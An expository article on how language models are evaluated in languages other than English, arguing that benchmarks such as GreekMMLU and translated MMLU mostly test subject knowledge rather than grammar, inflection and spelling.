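# How language models are tested in languages other than English, and why knowledge is tested more than grammar

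## Knowing facts in a language and knowing the language

Most large language models learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing that are mainly in English, but developers offer them in dozens of other languages, sometimes hundreds. To show that a model works in a language, a developer usually publishes a score for how many exam questions, quiz items or mathematics problems it answers correctly in that language. Far fewer tests check whether the model inflects Greek nouns properly, notices a grammatical error in Korean or spells Swahili correctly.

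*GreekMMLU* (Zhang, Konomi and colleagues, 2026) contains 21,805 multiple-choice questions from Greek school, university, professional and government exams, covering 45 subjects from mythology to driving rules. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, correctly answered 93.16% of the public questions, compared with about 30% for guessing. The model very probably knows a good deal of Greek, but this score is weak evidence of that because the questions mostly test subject knowledge. One asks which deities of Greek mythology belong to the arts and letters, with the Nymphs, the Charites, the Erinyes and the Muses as options. Only 148 of the 16,857 public questions come from the primary-school material on grammar, word forms, syntax and spelling. If every question counts equally, a model could get all 148 wrong and lose less than one percentage point.

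### How a benchmark turns answers into a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon nobody can observe directly. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step reasoning, the task is a set of school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches the answer key.

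Testers can score multiple-choice questions in two ways. A language model assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so a tester can enter the question and count the most probable of the offered answers as the model's choice. Zhang and colleagues did this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold the probabilities, so for those models the tester asks for the letter of the answer and has a program look for it in the reply. Zhang and colleagues accepted Latin letters in place of Greek ones and converted them, so a model could earn full marks without writing any Greek characters.

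In a short-answer item, the model writes a word, a number or a phrase, and a program compares it with a list of accepted answers. A correct answer missing from the list counts as an error. Free writing is harder to mark. Human raters can mark it, a second language model can judge it, or a program can give partial credit for similarity to a reference answer. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17.1% on a model as judge and 13.0% on human ratings. A person or program that marks free writing in Greek must also be good enough at Greek to spot the mistakes.

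### Knowledge, reasoning and language competence

Suppose a test asks, in Greek, how many years passed between the fall of Constantinople and the start of the Greek War of Independence. The model needs knowledge of two dates, 1453 and 1821, and simple reasoning to subtract one from the other. It also needs language competence, which is command of the language's own rules, as distinct from knowledge of the world. It must understand the question and, if the tester wants the answer in words, write τριακόσια εξήντα οκτώ χρόνια ("three hundred and sixty-eight years"), with the word for "three hundred" in the neuter to agree with the word for "years". The tester cannot tell from a wrong answer which of the three abilities failed, and a correct "368" in digits hardly tests language competence.

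In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the cognitive scientists Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) draw a similar distinction between formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, and functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language in the world, which includes factual knowledge, reasoning and social understanding. They base the distinction on neurological evidence. People with global aphasia, often caused by a stroke, lose nearly all their language but may still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. Mahowald and colleagues warn against inferring that a model thinks well because its language is good, or that its language is poor because it thinks poorly. Inferring that a model has good Greek because it does well on an exam in Greek is the converse of the first inference, and logic supports it no better. The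 mistake does little harm in English because, by their assessment, models had already come close to human level in formal competence, but nobody can assume the same of a language with a small share of the training text.

It is less clear that the division exists inside the models. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, searched five models for the circuit behind each of ten tasks, meaning the small part of the network that is enough to perform the task. Circuits for formal tasks overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks, as one would expect if the two abilities were separate. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with one another, although each performed other formal tasks better than functional ones. So language competence may well be several skills rather than one, and a model that gets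 verb agreement right is not necessarily good at spelling.

Reasoning appears to depend least on the language of the question. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarises work by Hu and colleagues (2024), who found that models struggle to retrieve facts across languages, while reasoning that needs no facts carries over almost perfectly. Many recent models also write out their intermediate steps mostly in English, whatever language the user chose. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap* (2026), versions of one model that reasoned in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili trailed versions that reasoned in English by only 1.9 to 3.5% on average. A mathematics problem in Greek may therefore require Greek only to read the question and phrase the reply, or only to read the question if the reply is a number.

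### Grammar, word forms and spelling

Grammar, in the narrow sense used here, is the set of rules for combining words into sentences. The Greek sentence Τα σκυλιά στο δωμάτιό μου κοιμούνται means "the dogs in my room are sleeping". The singular verb κοιμάται ("is sleeping") would be wrong here, because the verb has to agree with the word for "dogs", even though the word for "room" is closer.

Morphology is the way words are built and change form. Inflection is the part of morphology that marks case, number, person, tense and the like. *MORFES* (Perros, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Greek inflection, gives the example of the noun παύση ("cessation"). Its genitive, the form for "of cessation", is παύσης in everyday Greek and παύσεως in a more formal style. Both are correct, but παύσους, which has an ending from another class of nouns, is incorrect.

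Orthography covers a language's spelling rules, including its script and accents. In Greek, for example, only the position of the accent distinguishes the written words νόμος ("law") and νομός ("prefecture", an administrative district).

A history question translated into Greek might read Πότε άρχισε η Γαλλική Επανάσταση; ("When did the French Revolution begin?"), with the options 1776, 1789, 1815 and 1848. A reader who recognizes the words for "French" and "Revolution" and knows the date will choose 1789, without needing to know the gender of Επανάσταση, its genitive or where its accent goes. The same reader could still answer Πότε άρχισαν ο Γαλλικό Επανάσταση; even though the verb is wrongly plural, the article wrongly masculine and the adjective wrongly neuter. Some knowledge questions require more skill in the language, such as those that depend on a small negative word or follow a long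 passage. But they mostly test comprehension, and a model can comprehend a form that it could not produce.

Experiments with damaged questions support this, up to a point. *How much should you ask?* (2018) describes English question-answering systems that could still return the right answer after more than 90% of the words in a question had been deleted, though those systems are very old by the standards of the field. Semenov and Sennrich (2025) ran a closer test in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*. They examined a collection of facts whose makers had translated sentence templates and names separately and then combined them, which left many sentences with wrong word endings. The Russian sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, for instance, uses the masculine form of "was born". They compared these sentences with fluent translations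 of the same facts, counting a success when the model Llama-2-7B ranked the true answer above as many as 50 false ones.

| Language | Clumsy sentences | Fluent sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2% | 58.6% |
| Czech | 57.9% | 67.0% |
| Ukrainian | 48.8% | 52.5% |
| Croatian | 70.7% | 70.4% |

Fluent wording helped in three of the four languages, so the way a question is written can affect whether the model retrieves a fact. Still, the model retrieved about half the facts or more even when the sentences were badly written. The comparison does not isolate the effect of inflection, because the badly written sentences also contained poorly chosen words. The model tested, Llama-2-7B, also dates from 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

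*When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that Mistral answered fewer factual questions correctly than Llama on every dataset in the study, although Mistral has the better reputation in languages other than English. The researchers took this as possible support for the idea that recall of facts works independently of general language ability, but the two models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle that. In the same experiments, most models did better when a question was asked in its original language than in English translation, so the language of a question can help a model recall a fact even if the model's general skill in that language does not.

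### Construct validity

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is said to measure. It depends on the claim being made as well as on the test. The GreekMMLU score is reasonable evidence that a model knows the content of Greek exams, but poor evidence that it has a command of Greek. The field's terminology makes these two claims easy to confuse. MMLU stands for "massive multitask language understanding", and Zhang and colleagues present their results as an analysis of "native Greek language understanding".

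The problem extends beyond Greek and beyond multilingual tests. Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 expert reviewers, examined 445 papers from six leading conferences, each of which introduced a benchmark for language models. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately, but small corrections would not change the overall pattern.

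One of their recommendations is to measure only the phenomenon being tested. If an item unavoidably draws on a second ability, the tester should measure that ability separately and allow for it. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected exam questions in 91 languages and tested models on each question in both the original language and English translation. Some of the questions, such as those in physics or pure mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. On these, the small model Llama 3.1-8B scored 53.8% in English and 37.5% in the original languages, where guessing would score 25%. The content is the same in both versions, so most of the gap presumably comes from trouble with the language. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, scored slightly lower in English (76.0%) than in the original languages (78.7%).

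A low score on a knowledge test can thus hide a language problem, which the paired questions help to expose. Every item is multiple choice, however, so the questions test only reading. GPT-5.5's result shows that it understood them about as well, on average, in 91 languages as in English, but not how well it writes any of those languages.

### Comparing tests by how they rank models

If two tests measure the same ability, they should put models in roughly the same order. Rank correlation expresses this as a number from −1 to 1. At 1 the two orders are identical, at −1 one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 they are unrelated. The usual version is Spearman's. With no ties, one takes the difference *d* between each model's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For *n* models,

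ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

Here are five models from GreekMMLU, ranked once by their score on science and technology questions and once by their score on the humanities.

| Model | Science and technology | Rank | Humanities | Rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.82 | 1 | 92.88 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 79.31 | 2 | 74.81 | 5 | 9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 78.90 | 3 | 79.14 | 3 | 0 |
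| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 77.03 | 4 | 82.20 | 2 | 4 |
| EuroLLM-22B-Instruct | 69.78 | 5 | 75.31 | 4 | 1 |

The squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.30, a weak agreement between two halves of the same exam in the same language. Without Qwen3-30B, ρ for the remaining four models rises to 0.80. Five models are too few to prove much, and the result also depends on which models are compared. Across the full list, which runs from models near guessing level up to Gemini 3 Flash, the two columns agree far more closely, because almost any test separates very weak models from very strong ones. Ranks also ignore the size of the scores, so two tests can order models identically even if the best model gets 95% on one and 40% on the other.

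Tests can also rank models alike without measuring the same ability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly to each other as benchmarks of the same ability did. One possible explanation, which their method cannot rule out, is that a general strength raises a model's scores on every benchmark. In a smaller comparison of reasoning, comprehension and the refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared subject did. A knowledge test and a grammar test might therefore rank models alike partly because both are multiple choice. Desai and colleagues left out benchmarks in other scripts, so for Greek this is only a reason for caution.

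Even a strong correlation can mislead someone choosing a single model. Romanou and colleagues found that rankings within individual languages mostly followed the overall ranking, yet the overall winner, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came first in only 55 of the 91 languages. In 8 of the other 36, the gap between Gemini and the top model was statistically clear.

### Missing languages and missing abilities

Some languages have no test at all. Romanou and colleagues count more than 1,000 languages in the text collections that developers use for training, while earlier benchmarks of factual knowledge covered at most 44. Their own benchmark covers 91, about twice as many, but still leaves out the great majority.

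Languages other than English have many tests, but none for certain abilities. Greek tests have covered translated exams, reading comprehension, news summaries, and questions on finance and law. The developers of Meltemi and Krikri, two models built for Greek, reported results on knowledge and general benchmarks. Perros and colleagues point out that none of these benchmarks tests grammatical form.

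Creating benchmarks for more languages does not by itself test more abilities. If a developer translates a history exam into fifty languages that had no benchmark before, those languages now have one, but their case endings, verb forms and accents remain untested.

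## A count of more than 2,000 multilingual benchmarks

There are many benchmarks in languages other than English. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, counted 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024 that contain at least one multilingual benchmark. They call any benchmark that is not only in English "multilingual", so a test in Hungarian alone counts.

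### Choosing and labelling the papers

Wu and colleagues began with 370,000 papers from the computational-linguistics section of arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. They used a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to discard papers whose abstracts looked irrelevant, and people then checked the rest. They do not estimate how many relevant papers the model discarded. Three of the researchers labelled the remaining papers by date, languages, task, size, subject area, translation method, and the creators' institutions and countries.

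The count excludes English-only benchmarks, training data, and tests that involve images, sound, programming languages, language identification or machine translation. Excluding translation matters here because a model translating a sentence into Greek has to choose the Greek endings and accents itself, which it doesn't have to do when answering a multiple-choice question.

Even without the English-only benchmarks, English appears most often, nearly 1,000 times, because many benchmarks that cover several languages include it. Chinese, Spanish, French and German are also near the top. Most of the papers (66.5%) focus on discriminative tasks, in which the model picks a label or an answer, while 23.5% focus on generative tasks, in which it writes text, and 10.0% have both. Text classification, such as sorting news articles by topic, was the largest task throughout. Question answering and reading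 comprehension grew fast, especially after large language models spread in 2023.

News supplied the material for 17.0% of the benchmarks, social media for 13.3% and Wikipedia for 9.6%. Education, which presumably includes most school and university exams, supplied 6.5%. Institutions in China, India, Germany, the UK and the US produced at least 40% of the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues estimated the total cost at more than $11 million, but they assumed ten cents per test item.

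They also looked at what people ask language models to do, using 10,000 requests in each of six languages from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, two public collections of conversations. A model sorted the requests by purpose, and writing tasks made up 30 to 45% of them in every language. The people who use these research sites may not be typical, but they most often want a model to write something, while most of the papers test whether it can choose the correct option.

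None of the labels separates knowledge from command of a language. An acceptability judgment (deciding whether a sentence is grammatical) is a form of text classification, so it would be grouped with sorting news by topic. A question about Greek mythology and a question about the genitive of παύση would both count as question answering. The number of grammar tests among the 2,024 papers is therefore unknown. But the largest task is not a knowledge test, so knowledge tests were not the most common kind of published benchmark.

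### A taxonomy with a place for grammar

In *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape*, Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues (2025) propose categories that would separate the two. They started from a 2023 catalogue by the AI Verify Foundation, a Singaporean AI testing organization, and expanded the part on language because models tend to perform worse outside English.

Their scheme has separate top-level categories for "language capabilities" and "knowledge and reasoning". Language capabilities include "general linguistic competence", which they divide into grammar, style, and conversation and pragmatics (what a speaker means beyond the literal words). The grammar category covers writing grammatical text and finding or correcting errors. Their examples are English and Hungarian collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and PLCC, a Polish test of language and culture.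 They put MMLU and its translations under general knowledge. GreekMMLU would belong there too, although it might get a second label for its few grammar questions, since the scheme allows several labels per benchmark.

The scheme has no separate category for inflection or spelling. It can show which languages have a grammar test, but a user would have to open each test to see whether it covers case endings or accents, though Vintar and colleagues say that others can add categories as needed. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) instead sorts tests of linguistic competence by whether the model has to apply grammatical rules, analyse a language as a linguist would, or explain grammar as a teacher would.

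Vintar and colleagues call for a European registry of benchmarks but do not count them. This searchable database would record the abilities each benchmark tests, along with its language, size, accessibility and origin. For origin, Vintar and colleagues distinguish original tests, machine translation with or without human revision, human translation, and full localization, in which translators also replace questions that do not suit the new culture. Developers could use the registry to see which abilities nobody has tested in a given language.

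### Counting tests by ability

The closest thing to a count by ability comes from Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*. They examined 51 benchmarks, many of them collections, which together contain 242 datasets in 219 languages. The model Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the details from the papers and people checked them. The unit is one dataset in one language, so a dataset in 20 languages counts 20 times. The April 2026 version of the survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues has a chart of about 2,400 such pairs by task, including these:

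| Kind of test | Dataset–language pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 350 | 15% |
| Sentiment and other classification | 258 | 11% |
| Finding or giving answers to questions | 179 | 7% |
| Mathematics and reasoning | 154 | 6% |
| Reading comprehension | 133 | 6% |
| Exam questions in the style of MMLU | 123 | 5% |
| Linguistic probing | 93 | 4% |

Linguistic probing is the category closest to language competence, but it covers more than grammar. For example, XGLUE and AfroBench test whether models can label words as nouns, verbs and so on. A model could do this well and still use the wrong word endings when it writes.

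Exam questions are hardly more common than linguistic probing. Knowledge tests are far ahead only if they include other question answering and reading comprehension, which brings the total to 435 pairs, or 18%. Uppadhyay and colleagues conclude that question answering and knowledge dominate in every region, but in their chart Sub-Saharan Africa has 141 pairs for translation and 88 for the three kinds of question answering combined. The figures are rough. Safety tests make up about 25 pairs in the text, but those in the chart add up to 104. The 51 benchmarks are a selection of well-known and recent ones, and a different selection could give different shares.

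For Arabic alone, the imbalance looks greater. In *AraLingBench*, Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) describe most of the more than 40 Arabic benchmarks as knowledge-intensive. They list 12 of these, on subjects from law and medicine to dialects, and judge that none targets core linguistic skills. They were introducing a grammar and spelling test, so they had a reason to stress the gap. But *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025), a review of the same field, also lacks a separate group for grammar. Its four groups are knowledge, language-processing tasks, culture and dialects, and particular properties such as safety. Some grammar tests could still be among the language-processing tasks.

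### Which languages have benchmarks

Of the 219 languages that Uppadhyay and colleagues found, 62 are from Sub-Saharan Africa, 45 from Europe and 43 from South Asia. Only 2 are from Oceania, where people speak more than 1,400 languages. Hindi, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and Arabic each appear in at least 19 datasets, but 82 languages appear in only one benchmark, so there is no second one to check it against if it is faulty.

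The range of abilities tested also varies between languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues used an existing six-level scale of how much digital material a language has. The 10 languages on the top level have tests for a median of 14 kinds of task. The 160 languages on the three lowest levels are called low-resource because developers have little digital text in them to train models on. They typically have tests for one to three kinds of task. On the lowest level, translation and classification account for 54% of the dataset–language pairs, linguistic probing for 4% and MMLU-style exams for 3%. A speaker of one of these languages may therefore find no published score for either grammar or school knowledge.

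### Translated tests and original tests

Of the benchmarks that Wu and colleagues counted, 61.4% were not translations. Human translators produced 13.2%, and the machine translation tools named in the survey together produced 19.4%. Google Translate was the most common of these tools.

This seems to conflict with what researchers usually write about the field. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) describes machine translation of English tests as the dominant approach among knowledge benchmarks, and *M-GATE* (2026), which introduces a test of grammatical errors and translation, says that the dominant multilingual benchmarks do not test grammar. But these statements are about the few benchmarks that developers use to compare and advertise large models, while Wu and colleagues counted every paper equally, however many developers use its benchmark.

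Uppadhyay and colleagues checked 23 model releases from between 2024 and 2026 and found that developers use few multilingual benchmarks. About a third of the releases reported none. The most frequently cited were INCLUDE, FLORES-200 and MGSM, with only four releases each. INCLUDE consists of local exam questions first written in the languages it tests, FLORES-200 tests translation, and MGSM contains school mathematics problems translated from English. None of the three is a grammar test. Developers almost never reported results on original collections such as AfroBench or MILU, a benchmark for Indian languages.

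The share of translations also depends on whether one counts datasets or dataset–language pairs. Of the 242 datasets, 53% are original and 35% are translations from English. Of the pairs, 36% are native and 56% are translations. Suppose three teams each write a test in their own language, and a fourth translates an English test into ten other languages. Three of the four tests are original, but ten of the thirteen pairs are translations, and the translated test is the only one available in those ten languages.

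### Agreement with human judgments

Wu and colleagues also checked whether benchmarks rank models in the same order as people do. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where users compare the replies of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the two rankings for 30 models on eight benchmarks in Chinese, French, German, Spanish and Russian, using votes up to the end of 2024.

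| Benchmark | Content | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | School mathematics | 0.711 (Russian) | 0.855 (Chinese) |
| ARC | School science | 0.735 (French) | 0.818 (Chinese) |
| HellaSwag | Everyday common sense | 0.684 (French) | 0.811 (Russian) |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.547 (Chinese) | 0.773 (Russian) |
| XNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.233 (Chinese) | 0.588 (Russian) |
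| Global-MMLU | Exam questions, human translation | 0.331 (Russian) | 0.487 (Chinese) |
| MMLU | Exam questions, machine translation | 0.303 (Russian) | 0.473 (Chinese) |
| XQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 0.110 (Chinese) | 0.301 (German) |

Results on the science and mathematics tests agreed well with the votes, at roughly 0.70 to 0.85, while XQuAD results agreed poorly, at 0.11 to 0.30. HellaSwag has no figure for Chinese, and XQuAD has none for French. For Chinese, Wu and colleagues added CMMLU, a set of real questions from Chinese exams. Its agreement with the votes was 0.68, compared with 0.47 for the machine translation of MMLU and 0.49 for the human translation. The researchers conclude that translating English benchmarks is not enough and that localized ones are crucial.

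The evidence for this conclusion is thin. The comparison covers one language and 30 models, all open-weight and fairly small, with 1 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some, such as Llama 2, were already old when the survey appeared. With 30 models, the usual approximation gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.43 to 0.84 for CMMLU and 0.14 to 0.71 for the machine-translated MMLU, which overlap a good deal. Because the same models took both tests, the difference could be more certain than the overlap suggests, but Wu and colleagues did not report a statistical test of the difference. CMMLU also has different questions from MMLU, so the subject matter may explain part of the gap.

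ARC is a more serious problem for their conclusion. Its versions in the five languages came from Google Translate, yet in Chinese its scores agreed with the voters more closely (0.82) than CMMLU's did. Human translation of MMLU improved agreement over machine translation by less than 0.03 in every language. A test's subject seems to matter at least as much as whether it was translated.

Wu and colleagues suggest that the science and mathematics tests predict human votes well because reasoning depends little on the language and survives imperfect translation. That is plausible, but it also means a benchmark can predict the votes without testing much language. MGSM, whose answers are only numbers, reached 0.71 even in Russian, its weakest language. The voters judged whole replies, in which correct facts and useful advice count along with good grammar, and a generally stronger model tends to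 do better on all three. Wu and colleagues did not include a grammar benchmark, so it remains open whether one would have agreed with the voters more closely than the exams did.

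## MMLU and its translations

Many knowledge tests in other languages are based on MMLU, an English benchmark that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from anatomy and algebra to professional law and world religions. The score is accuracy, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%.

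None of MMLU's 57 subjects is a language, so a Greek translation of MMLU has no questions about Greek, while GreekMMLU has a few. Including English grammar questions in MMLU would not have done much to test Greek, because a question about the English past perfect is still about English when translated into Greek.

### From one English exam to dozens of languages

MMLU first spread to other languages through machine translation. In 2023 Lai and colleagues used GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, to translate it into 26 languages. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou et al., 2025) calls this the most widely used translation. OpenAI later released MMMLU, for which professional translators translated the questions into 14 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba. Singh and colleagues built their own benchmark, Global-MMLU, partly on OpenAI's work. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang et al., 2025)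 translated MMLU-Pro, a harder English successor to MMLU. Another group produced EU20-MMLU for 20 official languages of the European Union.

| Version | Languages besides English | Options per question | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMLU | 14 | 4 | Professional translators |
| Global-MMLU | 41 | 4 | Google Translate, with human edits in some languages and MMMLU's text in 10 |
| MMLU-ProX | 28 | Up to 10 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, with checks by other models and by people |
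| EU20-MMLU | 20 | 4 | DeepL, a machine translation service |

For Global-MMLU, Singh and colleagues first used Google Translate to translate MMLU's 14,042 test questions into 41 languages. They chose it over GPT-3.5 after comparing the two on ChrF++, which scores a translation by the short strings of characters and words it shares with a reference translation. Paid professionals then edited the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and volunteers edited 11 others. For 10 more languages, the researchers used OpenAI's professional translations. The remaining 16 versions are unedited machine translations.

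The editing was less thorough than this list suggests. Professionals changed an average of 789 questions per language, or 38.5% of the portion set aside for editing, while volunteers changed 362, or 17.7%. These percentages imply that the portion had about 2,050 questions, roughly a seventh of the test, so the volunteers changed fewer than 3% of all the questions in a language. Many of the unchanged questions may have needed no edits, but Singh and colleagues think the edit rates depended more on people's time and resources than on the quality of the translations.

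Xuan and colleagues object to this mixture of methods. If professionals translated the German questions and a machine translated the Igbo ones, a lower score in Igbo could come from the translation or from the model. They therefore used one procedure for every language. Four specialists first spent about 20 hours repairing the English text, which had run-on words and options that did not fit their questions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 translated each question, then reviewed and revised its translation. A second model looked for serious discrepancies, and people checked these and retranslated where necessary. The second model was OpenAI's o3 for Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof, and GPT-4.1 for the rest.

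In 15 of the languages, two professional translators also rated a sample of 280 questions, about 2.4% of the 11,829 in each language. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness. Chinese averaged 4.84 for fluency and Wolof 4.42. Only the Yoruba law questions scored so low that the researchers had the whole subject translated again. Questions in the other 13 languages were not rated this way. The fluency marks apply only to the questions, not to anything the tested models wrote.

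### What a gap between languages can reveal

Like the paired questions in INCLUDE-2.0, MMLU-ProX can show that a model has trouble with a language. GPT-4.1 scored 79.8% in English, 71.9% in Swahili and 65.9% in Telugu. Translation mistakes may account for part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the translators' ratings were so high. However, Xuan and colleagues publish ratings for only some languages in their main comparison, and Telugu is not one of them.

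A small model, InternLM3-8B, failed in a more extreme way, scoring 40.8% in English and 1.5% in Nepali. Random guessing among ten options would score about 10%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could process. A knowledge test can therefore detect a model that barely operates in a language, but it would not detect one that understands Nepali well and writes it badly.

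Some questions also contain little of the language being tested. Xuan and colleagues instructed the translating model to leave formulas, program code and currency symbols unchanged, which is sensible because changing a formula could change the answer. As a result, though, a Wolof question made up mostly of algebra requires very little Wolof.

### How much of MMLU is about America

A question about American voting habits still requires knowledge of the United States after it is translated into Yoruba. To find out how many MMLU questions depend on such local knowledge, Singh and colleagues drew 50 questions at random from each of its 57 subjects, 2,850 in all. They asked 200 annotators, some professional and some volunteer, whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. Questions that required any of these counted as culturally sensitive, and the rest as culturally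 agnostic. One culturally sensitive question, from economics, is about a "Mom & Pop" business, an American phrase for a small family firm.

The annotators judged 28% of the questions to be culturally sensitive. Of these, 54.7% required only geographic knowledge, 32.7% only cultural knowledge, and 10.6% both. The remaining 2% involved a dialect.

Most of the required knowledge was Western. Of the geographic labels, 64.5% were for North America and 20.4% for Europe. Of the cultural labels, 86.5% were for Western culture, and almost three-quarters of those concerned the United States. South Asian culture accounted for 4.0%, East Asian for 3.1% and Middle Eastern for 2.7%.

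The share varies widely by subject. The annotators marked 68% of the humanities questions as sensitive, but only 3% (30 of 950) of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Every sampled question in world religions and in moral scenarios was sensitive, while 12 subjects, including econometrics and computer security, had none.

These labels matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model is useful in Nigeria, where local law is presumably more relevant than American law and a translated exam may not predict results on local ones. Singh and colleagues labelled the existing questions but wrote no new ones about other cultures, so Global-MMLU does not add a test of that local knowledge. The labels also do not separate knowledge from language competence, since a culturally agnostic question about econometrics tests knowledge as much as a culturally sensitive one about American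 foreign policy does.

### How far the rankings moved

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on each kind of question and compared these rankings with the ranking on the whole annotated sample in the same language. They report an average shift of 3.7 positions on the culturally agnostic questions and 7.3 on the culturally sensitive ones.

The published rank changes for 16 languages show that these figures, including the shift of 7.3 positions, are totals for all 14 models. The average shift per model is about a quarter of a place on the agnostic questions and half a place on the sensitive ones. No model in those 16 languages moved more than three places from its baseline rank. In the other languages, the largest shifts were five places, in Malagasy.

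Comparing the two subsets directly gives somewhat larger differences. In German and Spanish, the small model Qwen2.5-7B ranked four places lower on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones. Of the 16 languages, Hindi has the greatest overall disagreement. The squared rank differences for its 14 models add up to 40, so Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × 40 / (14 × 195) = 0.91.

That is still close agreement, and in the other 15 languages the agreement is closer, although the wide range of model sizes probably helps.

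It is also unclear how much of the movement is due to culture. The sensitive questions come largely from the humanities and social sciences, and the agnostic ones from science and medicine. A model that is relatively good at science will drop on the sensitive questions even if it knows as much about America as its rivals. Singh and colleagues use the same difference in subjects to explain why models scored higher on the sensitive questions overall. But in a smaller edition of the benchmark, with 200 questions of each kind per language, models scored lower on the sensitive ones.

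Singh and colleagues recommend that developers report the two subsets separately. This seems right to me because readers should know how much of a score depends on American topics, though the rankings alone would be a weak reason to do it.

### Whether a better translation changes the score

One reason to distrust machine translation is that a mistranslated technical term can make the correct option wrong or give two options the same meaning. Another is that professionals changed more than a third of their portion of Global-MMLU. Singh and colleagues conclude that human translation is essential for measuring models accurately, above all in low-resource languages. But an editor may change a sentence just because it sounds stiff, so the number of edits doesn't measure how many of the original translations would have led a model to the wrong answer.

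Sapenov and Savelka (2026), in *mmPISA-bench*, tested this more directly. They used questions from PISA, the international study of 15-year-olds' skills in reading, mathematics and science. Its organizers translate and check the questions carefully because they use the results to compare countries. Sapenov and Savelka found 25 multiple-choice questions, 14 on reading and 11 on mathematics, that needed no pictures and had official versions in 43 languages. They made a second version of each with Google Translate, and gave both versions to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, five times each at several levels of reasoning effort. For the tests without reasoning, they replaced Opus 4.5, which cannot run that way, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

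| Model and reasoning effort | Official translation | Google Translate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, high | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Claude, low | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Claude, none (Haiku) | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-5.1, low | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.1, none | 78.9% | 79.8% |

Scores on the machine translations were at least as high at every level. When the results are split by subject, only Claude's mathematics score fell, from 85.1% to 84.9%. Sapenov and Savelka suggest that good machine translation may often be adequate for large multilingual tests of reasoning where no official translation exists.

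For tests like this one, in these languages, they are probably right. But 25 questions are very few, and repeating them five times does not add new vocabulary or new kinds of sentence. Within one language, a single question that a model always gets wrong lowers its score by four percentage points. The reading questions were also easy for both models, which answered 98.0% and 95.0% of the official versions correctly, so a slightly worse translation was unlikely to lower their scores much. The 43 languages include Basque, Georgian and Kazakh, but none native to South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa, where the doubts about machine translation are greatest. PISA reading passages are also very different from questions about law in a language such as Yoruba.

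The result fits Wu and colleagues' finding that human translation of MMLU barely improved its agreement with human votes. Semenov and Sennrich found that fluent wording often helped, but filling in translated templates is much cruder than translating whole passages, and they tested a far weaker model.

The scores may be equal because Google's translations are about as good as the official ones. Or the translations may contain awkward phrases and wrong endings that a native speaker would notice but that do not affect which option a model chooses. Accuracy alone does not show which explanation is correct. If the second is even partly true, the scores are insensitive to some of what a grammar test would measure.

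One of the two researchers, who is fluent in Kazakh and Russian, also noticed that Claude reasoned partly in Russian when the question was in Kazakh. One question was about an online forum discussion of giving aspirin to a chicken, and Claude had to decide which of five replies were relevant. In one response, it reasoned in Russian and gave its final answer using the Kazakh words for "yes" and "no". The task required Claude to read Kazakh but write very little of it.

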